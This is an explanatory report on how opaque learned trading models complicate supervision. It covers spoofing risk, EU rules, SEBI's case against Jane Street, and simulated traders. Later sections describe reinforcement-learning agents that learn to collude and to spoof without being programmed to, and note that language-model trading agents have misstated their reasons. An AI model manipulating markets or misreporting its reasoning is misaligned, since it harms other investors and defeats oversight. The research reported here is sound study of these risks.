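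### Why order-book imbalance is hard to trace

One of the quantities that the firms commonly used was order-book imbalance, which compares the number of shares people are offering to buy with the number they are offering to sell. A common way to measure it is:

I = (buy − sell) / (buy + sell)

The result runs from −1, when there are only sell orders, to +1, when there are only buy orders. If a model used imbalance once, with a positive weight, anyone who could see the weight would know that more buy orders always raise the forecast. The AFM points out that a model might instead use imbalance in ten combinations with other features, such as imbalance multiplied by the recent price trend.

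Even three combinations are enough to cause difficulty. Suppose a model computes a score from imbalance (I), volatility (V, from 0 to 1) and recent trend (T, from −1 to +1):

z = 2I − 4IV + 3IT

Logistic regression, one of the methods the AFM encountered, turns such a score into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of zero means an even chance that the price will rise. Suppose also that the program buys when the probability is above 50 per cent and sells when it is below. The table shows the forecast in three markets with the same imbalance of 0.6.

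| Market | Volatility | Trend | Change in score per unit of imbalance | Probability of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, no trend | 0.1 | 0 | +1.6 | 72% |
| Volatile, no trend | 0.8 | 0 | −1.2 | 33% |
| Volatile, rising | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 54% |

The same surplus of buy orders makes the program buy in the first and third markets and sell in the second, so an operator cannot learn a single rule for how the model responds to imbalance. With ten combinations, the response depends on ten weights and on the current values of the other features involved. In a neural network, there may be no formula short enough to write down, and the firm may have changed the weights since the operator last looked.

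This matters because another trader can change the imbalance on purpose. Suppose the book holds orders to buy 500 shares and sell 500, so the imbalance is zero. A trader who wants to sell at a better price places orders to buy another 1,500 shares, intending to cancel them, and the imbalance rises to 0.6. In the calm market, the program forecasts a rise and buys, perhaps from that trader, who then cancels the false orders. This is spoofing, the offence to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty.

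A victim using the hand-written rule would have a fair chance of noticing the spoofing, since the signal that triggered its purchases would be written in the rule. A victim using the learned model would find that large buy orders had preceded some losing purchases, but similar orders at other times had preceded sales or had no clear effect. The AFM is concerned that spoofing could therefore go unnoticed for longer. It adds that rival firms often train on similar data and use similar features, so they may be able to predict roughly how others' models will respond, and steer them.

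The AFM presents this as a weakness in the models' design and gives no example of an attack that exploited it. In a paper the AFM cites, Wang and co-authors used simulated traders to show that spoofing can fool strategies that read the order book. They did not consider learned models in particular, so simpler programs are vulnerable too. A model with hundreds of features might even be harder to fool by changing one of them. The AFM's argument is more convincing about how long the victim would take to notice than about how often such attacks would succeed.

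A developer who suspects that imbalance led to a losing order can easily check by setting it to zero in the saved inputs and running the model again. Under the three-question test, the effect of imbalance on a particular order is not inherently opaque, provided that the firm has kept the inputs and the weights. It is much harder to explain why imbalance should have a negative effect in volatile markets. The model uses these weights because they fitted the past data best, and the AFM notes that a firm can add a feature that improves the forecast without understanding why it helps. The relationship might reflect how traders behave in volatile markets or be an accident of the data.

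### Whether it is enough to watch the output

Most of the firms told the AFM that they were not much concerned about explaining their models. They thought a supervisor should judge any trading program, whether learned or hand-written, by its orders, trades and cancellations, regardless of how it arrives at them. The Knight case partly supports this view, since a limit on outgoing orders would have prevented most of the damage.

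The AFM replied that when a program seems to have caused disorderly trading, somebody must explain its behaviour so that the firm and the supervisor can judge whether it was legitimate. Suppose a program places and cancels 5,000 orders in a minute. As with Sarao's orders, the cancellations alone would not show whether someone had designed the program to mislead other traders or its forecast had kept changing. If the firm has saved each forecast, it can show that every cancellation followed a change from "up" to "down". Without that record, it can say only that the program normally behaves well.

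The two sides disagreed less about what happens before a program goes into use. The AFM accepts that it may be difficult or even impossible to work out from a learned model how the program will trade in every situation, which leaves its output as the only evidence. It concludes that firms therefore need to test more. They might have to decide beforehand what would count as disorderly, run the program through every relevant set of market conditions, and simulate how other firms' programs would react.

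Firms also said that their surveillance systems would detect unintended behaviour and let them act immediately. The AFM answered that detecting a problem afterwards does not release a firm from its duty to prevent it.

Regular retraining also makes supervision harder. Supervisors look for suspicious patterns in each algorithm's trading, so firms must tell them which algorithm carried out each transaction. The AFM asks when an updated algorithm becomes a new one, for example after a firm retrains the model or adds a feature. If an algorithm keeps the same name through fifty rounds of retraining, a supervisor comparing its trades from January and June may be comparing two models that would have acted differently in the same market.

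Explaining each program separately may not explain how the whole market behaves. The AFM did not study whether learned models might all buy or sell at once, but it thought this "not unlikely" because the models use similar information from the order book. Min and Borch (2021) drew on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm for *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*. They describe automated markets in general as full of complex interactions and tightly coupled, so trouble in one part quickly spreads to others.

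### The model that a hedge fund refused to trade

Other parts of the financial industry have been more wary of models they cannot explain. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on interviews that a research team conducted with 182 people in the industry between late 2017 and late 2020. Of these, 45 had applied machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. Most of that group worked at trading firms, investment managers (mainly hedge funds) and brokers.

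One of them developed trading models at a large hedge fund in Britain. His team built a model that performed extremely well over ten years of backtests, which are trials of a trading strategy on past prices. "It was the best we had ever done," he said. Senior managers refused to use the model because the team could not explain where its predictions came from. Hansen and Borch also cite reports that Man Group and BlackRock, two large investment managers, had shelved models they found too opaque.

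The managers had good reason to want more than a backtest, because a team that tries enough strategies on the same past data will find some that look profitable by luck. If it tries 1,000 worthless strategies, each with an even chance of making money in any year, then each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making money ten years running, and on average about one will do so. A learned model with thousands of weights can have the same problem on a larger scale, by fitting patterns that occurred only by chance. This is called overfitting, and 12 of the 45 interviewees raised it as a risk.

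The usual check for overfitting is to keep some data out of the training and test the model on it afterwards. A model that does very well on the training data and badly on the held-out data has probably overfitted. But if the team keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the held-out data gradually becomes part of the training too. An explanation of why a pattern should exist, such as that prices rise when buyers outnumber sellers, is a different kind of evidence that also makes an accident less likely. It is not proof, because people can think of a plausible reason for almost any pattern after they have seen it.

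Some interviewees were more worried about how a model would behave in conditions absent from the data. A developer at an American hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that portfolio managers would never put money on a model they did not understand. He thought linear regression would always be around because it is intuitive, whereas nobody can keep track of a neural network with ten or more layers. He said it is risky to rely on a model under stress without some idea of how it reaches its output. A more dismissive software developer, who had worked at a high-frequency firm in Chicago, said the firm had hired people to recreate learned strategies that had made money elsewhere. The copies seldom worked as intended, and he compared the results to tossing a coin.

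Hansen and Borch call this doubt about a model's workings "critical model uncertainty". They argue that a firm adopts a learned model to reduce its uncertainty about the market, but then becomes uncertain about the model. They found a smaller number of firms that had committed entirely to complex models, but traders and portfolio managers at other firms tended to be uncomfortable with them.

The Dutch firms may have been much less concerned partly because they find out quickly when a forecast is wrong. Suppose a model is right 51 per cent of the time. Distinguishing this from luck with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 independent forecasts, because the margin of error on that many is roughly one percentage point. A high-frequency firm might make that many in a day, while an investor who made one forecast each trading day would need about 40 years. Real funds forecast many prices at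 once, so the difference is smaller in practice, but they still have far more reason than high-frequency firms to look for evidence besides results. They also invest other people's money. A former portfolio manager told Hansen and Borch that asset management firms would need to understand how a model had reached its answer.

Fast feedback shows only that a forecast works in the conditions of the past few days. A firm could have excellent results for a year without learning what its program would do in a crash.

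The same former portfolio manager thought a model should be transparent enough to show its basic logic but too complex for others to copy easily. If firms follow that advice, some of their models' opacity is deliberate, even though the complexity also improves the forecasts. That deliberate opacity would count as ordinary commercial secrecy under the three-question test, as long as the firm could still explain the model to its own managers and to regulators.

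An opaque model can also be useful when a person follows up its output. Hansen and Borch describe a large European bank that settled trades for its clients, many of them high-frequency firms, and lent them money to trade. The bank's risk team built a neural network to find unusual patterns in the clients' transactions, which numbered about four million a day on the local exchange alone. If a client that normally made one trade a second suddenly made ten thousand, the team would call and ask whether something was wrong. The network did not need to explain the pattern because the team could get an explanation from the client. A false alarm led only to an unnecessary phone call, whereas a false forecast in a trading program loses money before anyone can question it.

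### Attempts to explain the networks

Some firms that trade on neural networks have tried to explain them. Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied one firm's efforts to make sense of the predictions its trading system acted on. They found that the staff's dealings with the system were partly anthropomorphic (treating a machine as if it were human) and partly technomorphic (likening people to machines). Borch and Min compare the relationship to companionship between species. The comparison suggests a familiarity that comes from working with the system, as a rider may learn to anticipate a horse. Such familiarity could help an operator notice that something is wrong, but it would be less useful to a regulator who wanted to know why the firm had placed a particular order.

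In *Trading Beyond Understanding*, which the University of Copenhagen (2026) announced in June, Borch examines firms whose models generate the trading strategies themselves. Drawing on more than a decade of fieldwork and over 200 interviews, he describes these "trading automatons" as increasingly opaque even to their designers. These systems have more freedom than those in the AFM's sample, where a learned model supplied the forecast and people had written the rules for acting on it. The phrase "machine learning in trading" covers both groups, but a claim about one may not hold for the other.

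Researchers have also tested explanation methods on financial models whose workings they already know. *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, from the academic publisher KeAi, describes a study that used Shapley values to examine neural networks trained on the Heston model, a standard set of equations for pricing options when volatility changes at random. The networks had to calibrate the model by finding the settings that reproduce given option prices. Fully connected networks, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, were more accurate and easier to interpret than convolutional networks, which detect local patterns and usually do well on images.

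This work on the Heston model applies most directly to options trading, where the AFM found that firms used learned models to estimate volatility. It also shows that explanation methods can help a developer choose between designs. But researchers can check these explanations against the known structure of the Heston equations. Nobody has equivalent equations for an order book, so explanations of order-book forecasts can't be checked in this way.

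### What European rules require firms to understand

The European Union's detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm are in a 2017 regulation, RTS 6. Several of its requirements depend on somebody understanding the programs, though it does not mention AI. Compliance staff, who check that a firm follows the law, must have at least a general understanding of how its trading algorithms work and must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. Risk and compliance staff must also have enough knowledge and authority to challenge the traders. The firm must test its algorithms in an environment separate from live trading to ensure they do not behave in unintended ways.

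The AFM thinks a general understanding of a learned model has to include the basics of machine learning. A compliance officer should know, for instance, what a firm gives up when it chooses a neural network over a linear regression. RTS 6 allows the officer to know less than the developer because the officer can ask, which assumes that the developer has an answer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that a society understands more than any of its members because people can trust experts, and that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, disrupts this trust. Price forecasting is a much narrower use, but a compliance officer whose developer cannot explain a forecast is in a similar position.

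In February 2026, ESMA issued guidance on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading. It had reviewed firms' controls after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets and found that they were not always robust. Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a learned model can count as part of algorithmic trading even if it only influences decisions without sending orders. The implicit programs that the AFM described would therefore fall within the rules, whatever the firms call them. The guidance is not binding (ESMA, 2026), but firms can expect their supervisors to use it.

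The briefing also partly answers the AFM's question about when an updated algorithm becomes a new one. RTS 6 requires a firm to test again after any material change. ESMA says a firm should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a learned model, and warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material one. If a nightly update raised one weight by 1 per cent, the weight would be 82 per cent higher after 60 updates, but a firm that compared each version only with the previous night's would never see a large change.

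*Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary of the briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, sets out what ESMA expects on AI. Where an algorithm uses AI, the trading firm's general understanding should include how the AI affects the algorithm's decisions. Firms should consider their use of AI in the annual self-assessment required by RTS 6, and national authorities should check that they have done so. Firms therefore seem to need to know how a model generally behaves, such as which features matter most and when its forecasts tend to fail. It is not obvious that they must be able to give a reason for every order.

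ESMA also expects firms to have automatic controls that would work even if nobody understood a program's forecasts. Some should block any order that exceeds a set limit, including a limit on how often a strategy can repeat itself, and others should alert a trader. When setting the limits, a firm should consider the risks of signals from neural networks, reinforcement learning and similar methods. Both the trader in charge and a separate risk team should monitor the program as it runs.

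The partial understanding reported in the Bank of England survey arises mainly because many financial firms buy their models from someone else. ESMA's survey found that outside suppliers had developed 57 per cent of the models its respondents used. The briefing makes a firm solely responsible for an algorithm it has bought, and says the firm's contract with the supplier should give it access to test records and the power to stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. Such terms could remove much of the opacity caused by suppliers' secrecy, but they would not help a trading firm that cannot explain a model it trained itself.

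The EU's AI Act adds little to these duties for now. A trading program that meets the Act's definition of an AI system has to comply with it, including any transparency obligations that apply. But according to Macfarlanes, the Act does not currently treat trading as a "high-risk" use, the category with the heaviest requirements for permitted systems. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is subject to review every year.

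## Jane Street in India and simulated traders that learn to manipulate

In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of pushing a share index up and then down to profit from a much larger position in options. Jane Street denies it. If SEBI is right, people at the firm knew the purpose of the trades and disguised it. Researchers have also built simulated traders that learn, by trial and error, harmful strategies that nobody programmed. Legislators wrote most rules against market manipulation with people in mind, and the rules are harder to apply to such programs.

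### Why a small push can pay

The index was Bank Nifty, which tracks the shares of 12 Indian banks. A call option on the index pays out if the index finishes above a set level, the strike, and a put option pays out if it finishes below. In the last hours before they expire, options are cheap compared with the gains and losses they can produce. In SEBI's example, one rupee spent on them gives the same exposure as 100 rupees of shares.

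The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) contains SEBI's full interim order. The order compares options with shares by converting the options to a cash equivalent, the value of shares that would gain or lose as much from a small move in the index. On 17 January 2024, when a batch of Bank Nifty options expired, options turnover on this measure was 353 times the turnover in the banks' shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares in the index. A firm that could move the prices of those shares would therefore change the value of a far larger quantity of options, mostly held by people who watched the index and never traded the shares.

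### 17 January 2024

The index opened at 46,574 that morning, 3.2 per cent below the previous close, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. The table shows what SEBI says Jane Street then did. At about 83 rupees to the dollar, the morning's purchases came to roughly $526 million.

| | Bank shares and futures on them | Bank Nifty options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth | Added bearish positions equivalent to 321.1 billion rupees |
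| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold 53.7 billion rupees' worth | Closed some positions and let the rest expire |
| Result for the day | Loss of 0.6 billion rupees | Profit of 7.3 billion rupees |

Jane Street was the largest net buyer of the bank shares in the morning and the largest net seller in the afternoon. In most of these shares it accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of all trading while it was active. In the first eight minutes it bought 5.7 billion rupees' worth of the six biggest banks' shares and futures, and the index rose by about 600 points. At the same time it bought puts and sold calls, adding bearish options positions 15 times as large as those purchases. The index closed at 46,064.

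According to SEBI, the purchases held the index up while Jane Street sold overpriced calls and bought underpriced puts. The afternoon's sales then pushed the index down, which raised the value of the options position. SEBI treats the loss on the shares as a cost of the scheme. According to Informist's *SEBI bars Jane Street entities from securities market on index manipulation*, SEBI did not deduct such losses when it calculated how much money to seize.

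### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street told its employees in July 2025, according to press reports, that the trades were ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying the cheaper of two equivalents and selling the dearer. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike has the same result as buying the index, so option prices imply a level for it:

implied level = strike + price of call − price of put

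SEBI's order lists option prices for the first eight minutes of trading, enough to check whether there was anything to arbitrage. At the end of the first minute, a call with a strike of 47,000 cost 479.90 rupees and the matching put cost 144.90, which implies an index level of 47,335. The actual index, calculated from share prices, was at 46,814.

| Minute | Index | Level implied by options | Gap |
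|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:18 | 47,060 | 47,178 | 118 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

Other strikes give almost the same gap for the first minute, so the gap is unlikely to come from one stale price. A trader who bought the shares and sold the index through options at those prices could have locked in about 500 points, before costs, whichever way the market moved. The index also rose and the implied level fell as the gap closed, as they would under arbitrage.

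The defence can also account for two facts that SEBI finds suspicious. An arbitrage trader whose options expire in the afternoon has no reason to keep the shares overnight, so selling them the same day is normal. When the market falls, the share half of an arbitrage loses money while the options half gains. The share trades could therefore be part of an arbitrage even if, as SEBI argued, they made no economic sense on their own.

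The sizes of the two positions are much harder to reconcile with arbitrage. The two halves of an arbitrage should roughly match, but Jane Street's options position that morning was 7.3 times its share purchases. The unmatched part was equivalent to about 277 billion rupees and would have gained about 2.8 billion from a 1 per cent fall in the index. The share market was perhaps too small for a full match, because Jane Street was already making nearly a quarter of the purchases of many of the banks' shares, but it could still have sold fewer options. It was also entitled to bet on a fall in the index, as long as it was not deliberately causing that fall.

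The timing is also hard to explain as arbitrage, because the gap had almost disappeared by 9:22 but Jane Street went on buying for more than two hours. The gap could have reopened later in the morning, and repeating the calculation for each minute until 11:47 would show whether it did. In the afternoon, Jane Street also sold about 10 billion rupees' worth more than it had bought. Nearly all of the difference was in HDFC Bank futures, which it had barely bought in the morning. Closing an arbitrage would not require those extra sales, though they might have offset some other position.

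In August 2024 Jane Street had given SEBI a different explanation, that the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", delta being a trader's term for this kind of exposure. SEBI called the explanation bland. Buying shares does offset a bearish options position, but these purchases offset only about a seventh of the exposure the firm was adding at the same time.

### What the trading records show about intent

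SEBI's records identify the firm behind each trade, so SEBI could establish what Jane Street bought, when, at what price and with what result. The American investigators of the 2010 Flash Crash had no such records for shares. SEBI still had to infer Jane Street's purpose, which it did "by preponderance of probability", meaning that it found that purpose more likely than not.

Part of the inference rests on a measure of price impact that is weaker than it looks. For every trade, SEBI took the change in price from the previous trade and credited it to Jane Street or to everyone else. In ICICI Bank's shares that morning, Jane Street's total was +1,652.85 rupees and everyone else's was −1,659.30. But the share cost only about 990 rupees, and its price fell by only 6.45 rupees over the period.

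Suppose the best sell order for a share is at 100.05 and the best buy order is at 100.00. An impatient buyer pays 100.05, then an impatient seller accepts 100.00, and this happens 1,000 times. SEBI's method gives the buyer an impact of +50 rupees, although the share price has not risen overall. The measure shows that Jane Street was willing to pay more to buy quickly, but a manipulator and an arbitrage trader hurrying to close a price gap might both do that. It does not show how far the index would have fallen without the purchases.

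SEBI's choice of days is another limitation. SEBI ranked trading days by Jane Street's profit from Bank Nifty options, took the top 30, narrowed them to 17 expiry days, and added one day from an earlier review. It says it used profit only to decide where to look, but a sample of the most profitable days can't show how often the firm traded the same way and lost money. If Jane Street had also made large, quickly reversed share purchases on days when it had no options position that would benefit, the purchases would look less like part of a scheme.

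SEBI found the pattern of morning purchases and afternoon sales on 15 of the 18 days. On the other three, it alleges "extended marking the close", which means trading heavily near the end of the day to move the index level that determines option payouts. In the last hour of trading on 10 July 2024, Jane Street sold about 28 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and related futures, while its bearish options position grew from the equivalent of 272 billion rupees to 442 billion.

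Arbitrage is a poor explanation here because both halves of the trade were bets on a fall. Hedging is also a poor explanation, since a firm that wanted to reduce a bearish exposure would have been buying. The record of trades fits both remaining explanations, which are an ordinary bet placed in several markets at once and an attempt to lower the closing level.

Profit by type of trade helps to show motive. Between January 2023 and March 2025, Jane Street made 433 billion rupees on index options in India and lost 77 billion on shares, share futures and index futures. Overall it made 365 billion, which Fortune (2025) gives as $4.3 billion. On the 15 days of morning purchases and afternoon sales, it made about 39 billion on Bank Nifty options and lost 2 billion on the bank shares and futures. A firm with those figures would gain from moving the index, but so would any firm that hedged large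 options positions with shares.

On 6 February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, the National Stock Exchange wrote to two Jane Street companies, telling them to stop taking large positions of this kind and to stop the trading pattern. SEBI says that on 15 May Jane Street held a large bullish options position while buying 49 billion rupees' worth of share futures and 25 billion of index futures in the last two hours of trading. By then the firm could not claim to be unaware of the regulator's view, though it might still have believed that the view was wrong. The letter also cannot establish what anyone intended in January 2024. On SEBI's measure of price impact, the May evidence is mixed. In Reliance Industries futures, for example, other traders pushed the price up more than Jane Street did.

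Internal messages and program records could do more to settle the question. An e-mail proposing to push up the index before selling call options would be strong evidence for SEBI. A software log of the price gap that prompted each purchase could support the firm's arbitrage defence. In the American prosecution of Michael Coscia, a futures trader convicted of spoofing in 2015, the programmer who built his software testified that Coscia wanted something that acted like a decoy.

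Under the three-question test, the trades of January 2024 do not look inherently opaque, because somebody at Jane Street could presumably say why the firm made them. The dispute is over whether the firm gave SEBI the true reason. Jane Street had also tried hard to keep its strategy from competitors, which is ordinary secrecy. SEBI began its examination in April 2024 after reading news reports of a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused a rival of using its secret strategy for Indian options.

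### The appeal

SEBI barred four Jane Street companies from the Indian market and demanded about 48.4 billion rupees, or $570 million. ECGI, a research institute for corporate governance, reports that the firm deposited the full sum on 14 July 2025 while reserving its right to contest the findings. SEBI lifted the trading ban a week later.

Jane Street then appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for more of SEBI's records. Its case draws on two earlier reviews of its trading, one by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's surveillance department that December. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* says both reviews reportedly found no proof that the firm had moved the index to benefit its options. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, the firm said the exchange had examined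 16 of the 27 months covered by SEBI's order. The firm believes a complaint from a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates prompted SEBI to look again. If the firm's account of the reviews is accurate, officials with access to much of the same trading data reached opposite conclusions.

In September 2025 SEBI told the tribunal that it had already given Jane Street more than 10 gigabytes of data and was still investigating (Tiwari, 2025, *Sebi refuses more data to US trading firm Jane Street*). It had not yet issued the formal notice setting out its charges, which it said might go well beyond the interim order. In October 2026 Jane Street told the tribunal again that it had not manipulated the market (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*). SEBI replied the next day that the firm was asking for an "absurd" amount of data (VCCircle, 2026,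 *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data*).

The identity of the traders on the other side of Jane Street's orders is disputed. SEBI calls their identity irrelevant because it does not allege that they colluded with the firm. But SEBI does allege that the trades misled small investors, so it would be useful to know how many of the buyers of those calls were small investors and how many were professionals who could calculate the implied level themselves.

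Tiwari (2026) reports in *Jane Street appeal* that the tribunal reserved its decision on access to documents on 21 October 2026. More than fifteen months after the interim order, no tribunal had ruled on whether the trades were manipulative.

### Simulated speculators that learn to collude

A program trained by reinforcement learning to make a profit could manipulate a market without anyone intending it. Azzutti and Stiehl, in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, describe trading agents that might discover old and new forms of abuse on their own. These abuses include tacit collusion, in which competitors compete less without having agreed to.

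In the 2025 working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether trading programs could collude in a simulated market. In each round, a few programs acting as speculators learn what an asset is worth and choose how much to trade. They cannot communicate or see one another's orders. Other participants trade at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the combined orders.

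Each program uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each possible order in each situation, which can include the previous price. It usually chooses the order with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After every round it adjusts the estimate for the order it used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

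Here α sets how quickly the program learns and ρ sets how much it values future profit.

A simplified version with two speculators shows what they can gain by buying fewer shares. Suppose a share is worth $1.20 more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price by a tenth of a cent.

| Shares bought by A and B | Rise in price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 | 80 cents | $160 | $160 |
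| 300 and 300 | 60 cents | $180 | $180 |
| 450 and 300 | 75 cents | $202.50 | $135 |

When each speculator buys 400, neither can do better by changing its own order, so this is the competitive result. If they acted as a cartel, they would buy 300 each, but either could then gain by secretly buying 450. Dou, Goldstein and Ji measure collusion by how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the cartel level. In this example, a profit of $175 each would score 0.75.

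Their programs earned more than the competitive profit in two ways. When there was little random trading, they learned to punish. A program could not directly detect that its rival had bought too much, but when the last price was higher than expected, it traded aggressively for a while. In the example, cheating gains $22.50 once and then costs $20 for each round in which both return to buying 400, so two rounds of punishment are enough to deter a reasonably patient program. To test for this behaviour, the researchers forced one program to deviate. The others retaliated, and all of them later went back to smaller orders.

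When random trading was heavy, the programs could infer little about a rival's trades from an unexpected price, so punishment stopped working. Profits still stayed above the competitive level because the programs shared a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program correctly estimates that 400 shares will earn $160 and 300 shares will earn $150. It trades 400, but random buyers push the price up by a further 50 cents and it loses $40. With a learning rate α of 0.1, and ignoring future rounds, its estimate for 400 shares falls to $140. The program switches to 300 and rarely tries 400 again, so it has little chance to correct the estimate.

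The effect of good luck is temporary. If random sellers had pushed the price down by 50 cents, the estimate for 400 would have risen to $180, but the program would have kept buying 400 and later results would have corrected the estimate. Luck also affects the profit on large orders more than on small ones, so the programs tend to abandon the large ones. If only one program had this bias, it would earn $150 while its rival earned $200. When both have it, they earn $180 each. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this route "artificial stupidity".

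Other investors are worse off in either case. When speculators trade less on what they know, prices reflect less of that information and become a poorer guide to the asset's value.

There are good reasons to doubt that the results carry over directly to real markets. Q-learning programs may need an enormous number of rounds to settle on a strategy, and the simulated market follows the same rules throughout. Real markets change, and no firm would pay for that much experimenting with live orders. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel raised similar doubts in 2022 about earlier studies in which Q-learning programs set prices for goods. Real firms also differ in their data and software, and a newcomer can compete away the extra profit. None of the Dutch high-frequency firms the AFM questioned used reinforcement learning.

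The learning bias may be the more serious concern for regulators because it requires programs to make the same mistake, not to work out a system of threats. A shared mistake becomes more likely if many firms buy their software from a few suppliers or train it by the same standard methods. The simulations show that this can happen in a simple market, but not how often it would happen in a real one.

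### Learning to spoof

Other researchers have asked whether a program could discover for itself the kind of spoofing that Navinder Sarao practised. In principle, rewarding the program for profit is enough, even if it has no concept of misleading people. For example, a program trying to sell shares might happen to place a large buy order below the current price while exploring different actions. If other traders respond by raising their bids, the program sells at a better price and later cancels the buy order. It then raises its estimate of how profitable that sequence of actions is and becomes more likely to repeat it.

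In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Álvaro Cartea and co-authors modelled a market maker whose algorithm learns where to place orders. The algorithm manipulates the order book more often when it has a higher tolerance for the risk of holding shares, and it does so partly to return its holdings to their target level. Spoofing is the special case in which the algorithm does better if nobody trades against its misleading orders. Data from the Nasdaq exchange suggested that an algorithm could learn to manipulate the order book under real market conditions, but the study did not find one that had.

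In a 2020 study, Takanobu Mizuta ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best-performing strategies, in an artificial market. Manipulation emerged as the most profitable strategy, though he had not designed the algorithm to manipulate. A program can learn this only in a market that responds to its orders. If it trained only on recorded prices, it could not learn to spoof, because its false orders would never change the prices that followed. Firms that train their programs on realistic simulations to test them better could therefore also be giving them the chance to learn manipulation.

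These strategies can be discovered even though nobody writes them down. Dou, Goldstein and Ji could read their programs' tables and force a deviation to see what followed, which let them explain both routes to collusion. A firm could similarly put its program in a simulated order book and check whether it cancels large orders just before anyone can trade against them. If the program is a large neural network, this test would reveal its general behaviour more readily than the reason for a particular order.

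### The problem of intent

American law defines spoofing partly by the intent to cancel an order. This works for a person who hides that intent, because investigators have something to find. When a program learns to spoof, the developer asked for profit, the trader switched it on and the compliance officer saw good results, so perhaps no one intended to cancel any particular order. Azzutti and Stiehl argue that rules built on intent and causation can stop working for such programs. Causation is hard to establish because many programs respond to one another, and it may be impossible to tell whose orders produced a false price. Competition law has a further gap, since it generally prohibits agreements and these programs collude without making one.

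Asking the program for its reasons may not help either, since language-model agents in simulated trading have sometimes misstated their reasons for a trade.

The law could instead ban trades based on their effects. The European Union's ban covers trades that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and a regulator can impose a fine without proving intent. India's rules are in between. They define fraud to include acts done "whether in a deceitful manner or not", but only if the acts are meant to induce others to trade. SEBI therefore devoted much of its order to arguing about what Jane Street meant to do.

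A rule about effects alone would make learned manipulation easier to punish, but it would also catch honest traders, because intent is often what distinguishes them from manipulators. Anyone who buys 43.7 billion rupees' worth of bank shares in a morning will probably raise their price. A pension fund that did so because it wanted to own the shares would have given no false signal, even if it moved the index as much as Jane Street did. Martins Pereira (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, objects to the EU's approach for a different reason. She thinks it is a misconception that algorithmic trading has meaningfully increased the risk of manipulation, and would remove the parts of the EU definition added to address that risk.

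A court could also judge the firm by its precautions, asking whether a firm that rewarded a program only for profit had tested it for spoofing and whether it ignored signs of trouble. Recklessness of this kind is already enough for liability under some American fraud rules, and it fits a learned strategy better than a search for someone's intent to manipulate. *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, favours rules that apply before and after a program trades, with stricter treatment for riskier methods.

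### The American plan to obtain source code

In 2015 the CFTC, the American futures regulator, proposed requiring certain automated traders to keep their source code and hand it over on request, without the subpoena that investigators normally need. Trading firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that a leak or theft from the agency could ruin them. The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016 to require either a subpoena or a special request approved by its commissioners. In 2020 it withdrew the proposal and adopted broader principles that require exchanges to manage the risks of electronic trading. Investigators can still obtain code by subpoena once they have a case.

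Access to the code could have saved investigators much work on programs with hand-written rules. A few lines would have shown that Waddell & Reed's program sold faster as volume rose. Sarao's program kept large sell orders away from the best price, and its code would have been evidence that it did so by design. If Jane Street's rules for buying bank shares were in code, they might show whether the purchases depended on the price gap or on the size of its options position. Code would be less informative about a decision a trader made by hand.

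The source code of a program that had learned to spoof would look innocent, with a list of permitted orders, a reward for profit and a procedure for updating the weights. To find the spoofing, an investigator would also need the trained weights and a simulated market that responds realistically to orders. These would show what the program tends to do, but the investigator would still need the firm's test reports and e-mails to find out whether anyone there had known.

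## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and its 2021–22 ranking fault

Like the Dutch firms' trading programs, Facebook's main feed combines learned predictions with rules that people wrote. Models predict what a user will do with each post, and staff set a weight for each action. In 2018 Facebook changed those weights, and its own researchers later found that the change rewarded angry and divisive posts. In October 2021, posts that the company meant to hold back began to gain views, and its engineers did not fix the cause until March 2022.

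Much of the evidence on the 2018 change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to American authorities in 2021. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* cautions that most of them are posts and comment threads in which any employee could write. They show what some staff knew or believed, which was not always the company's view.

### How the feed ranks posts

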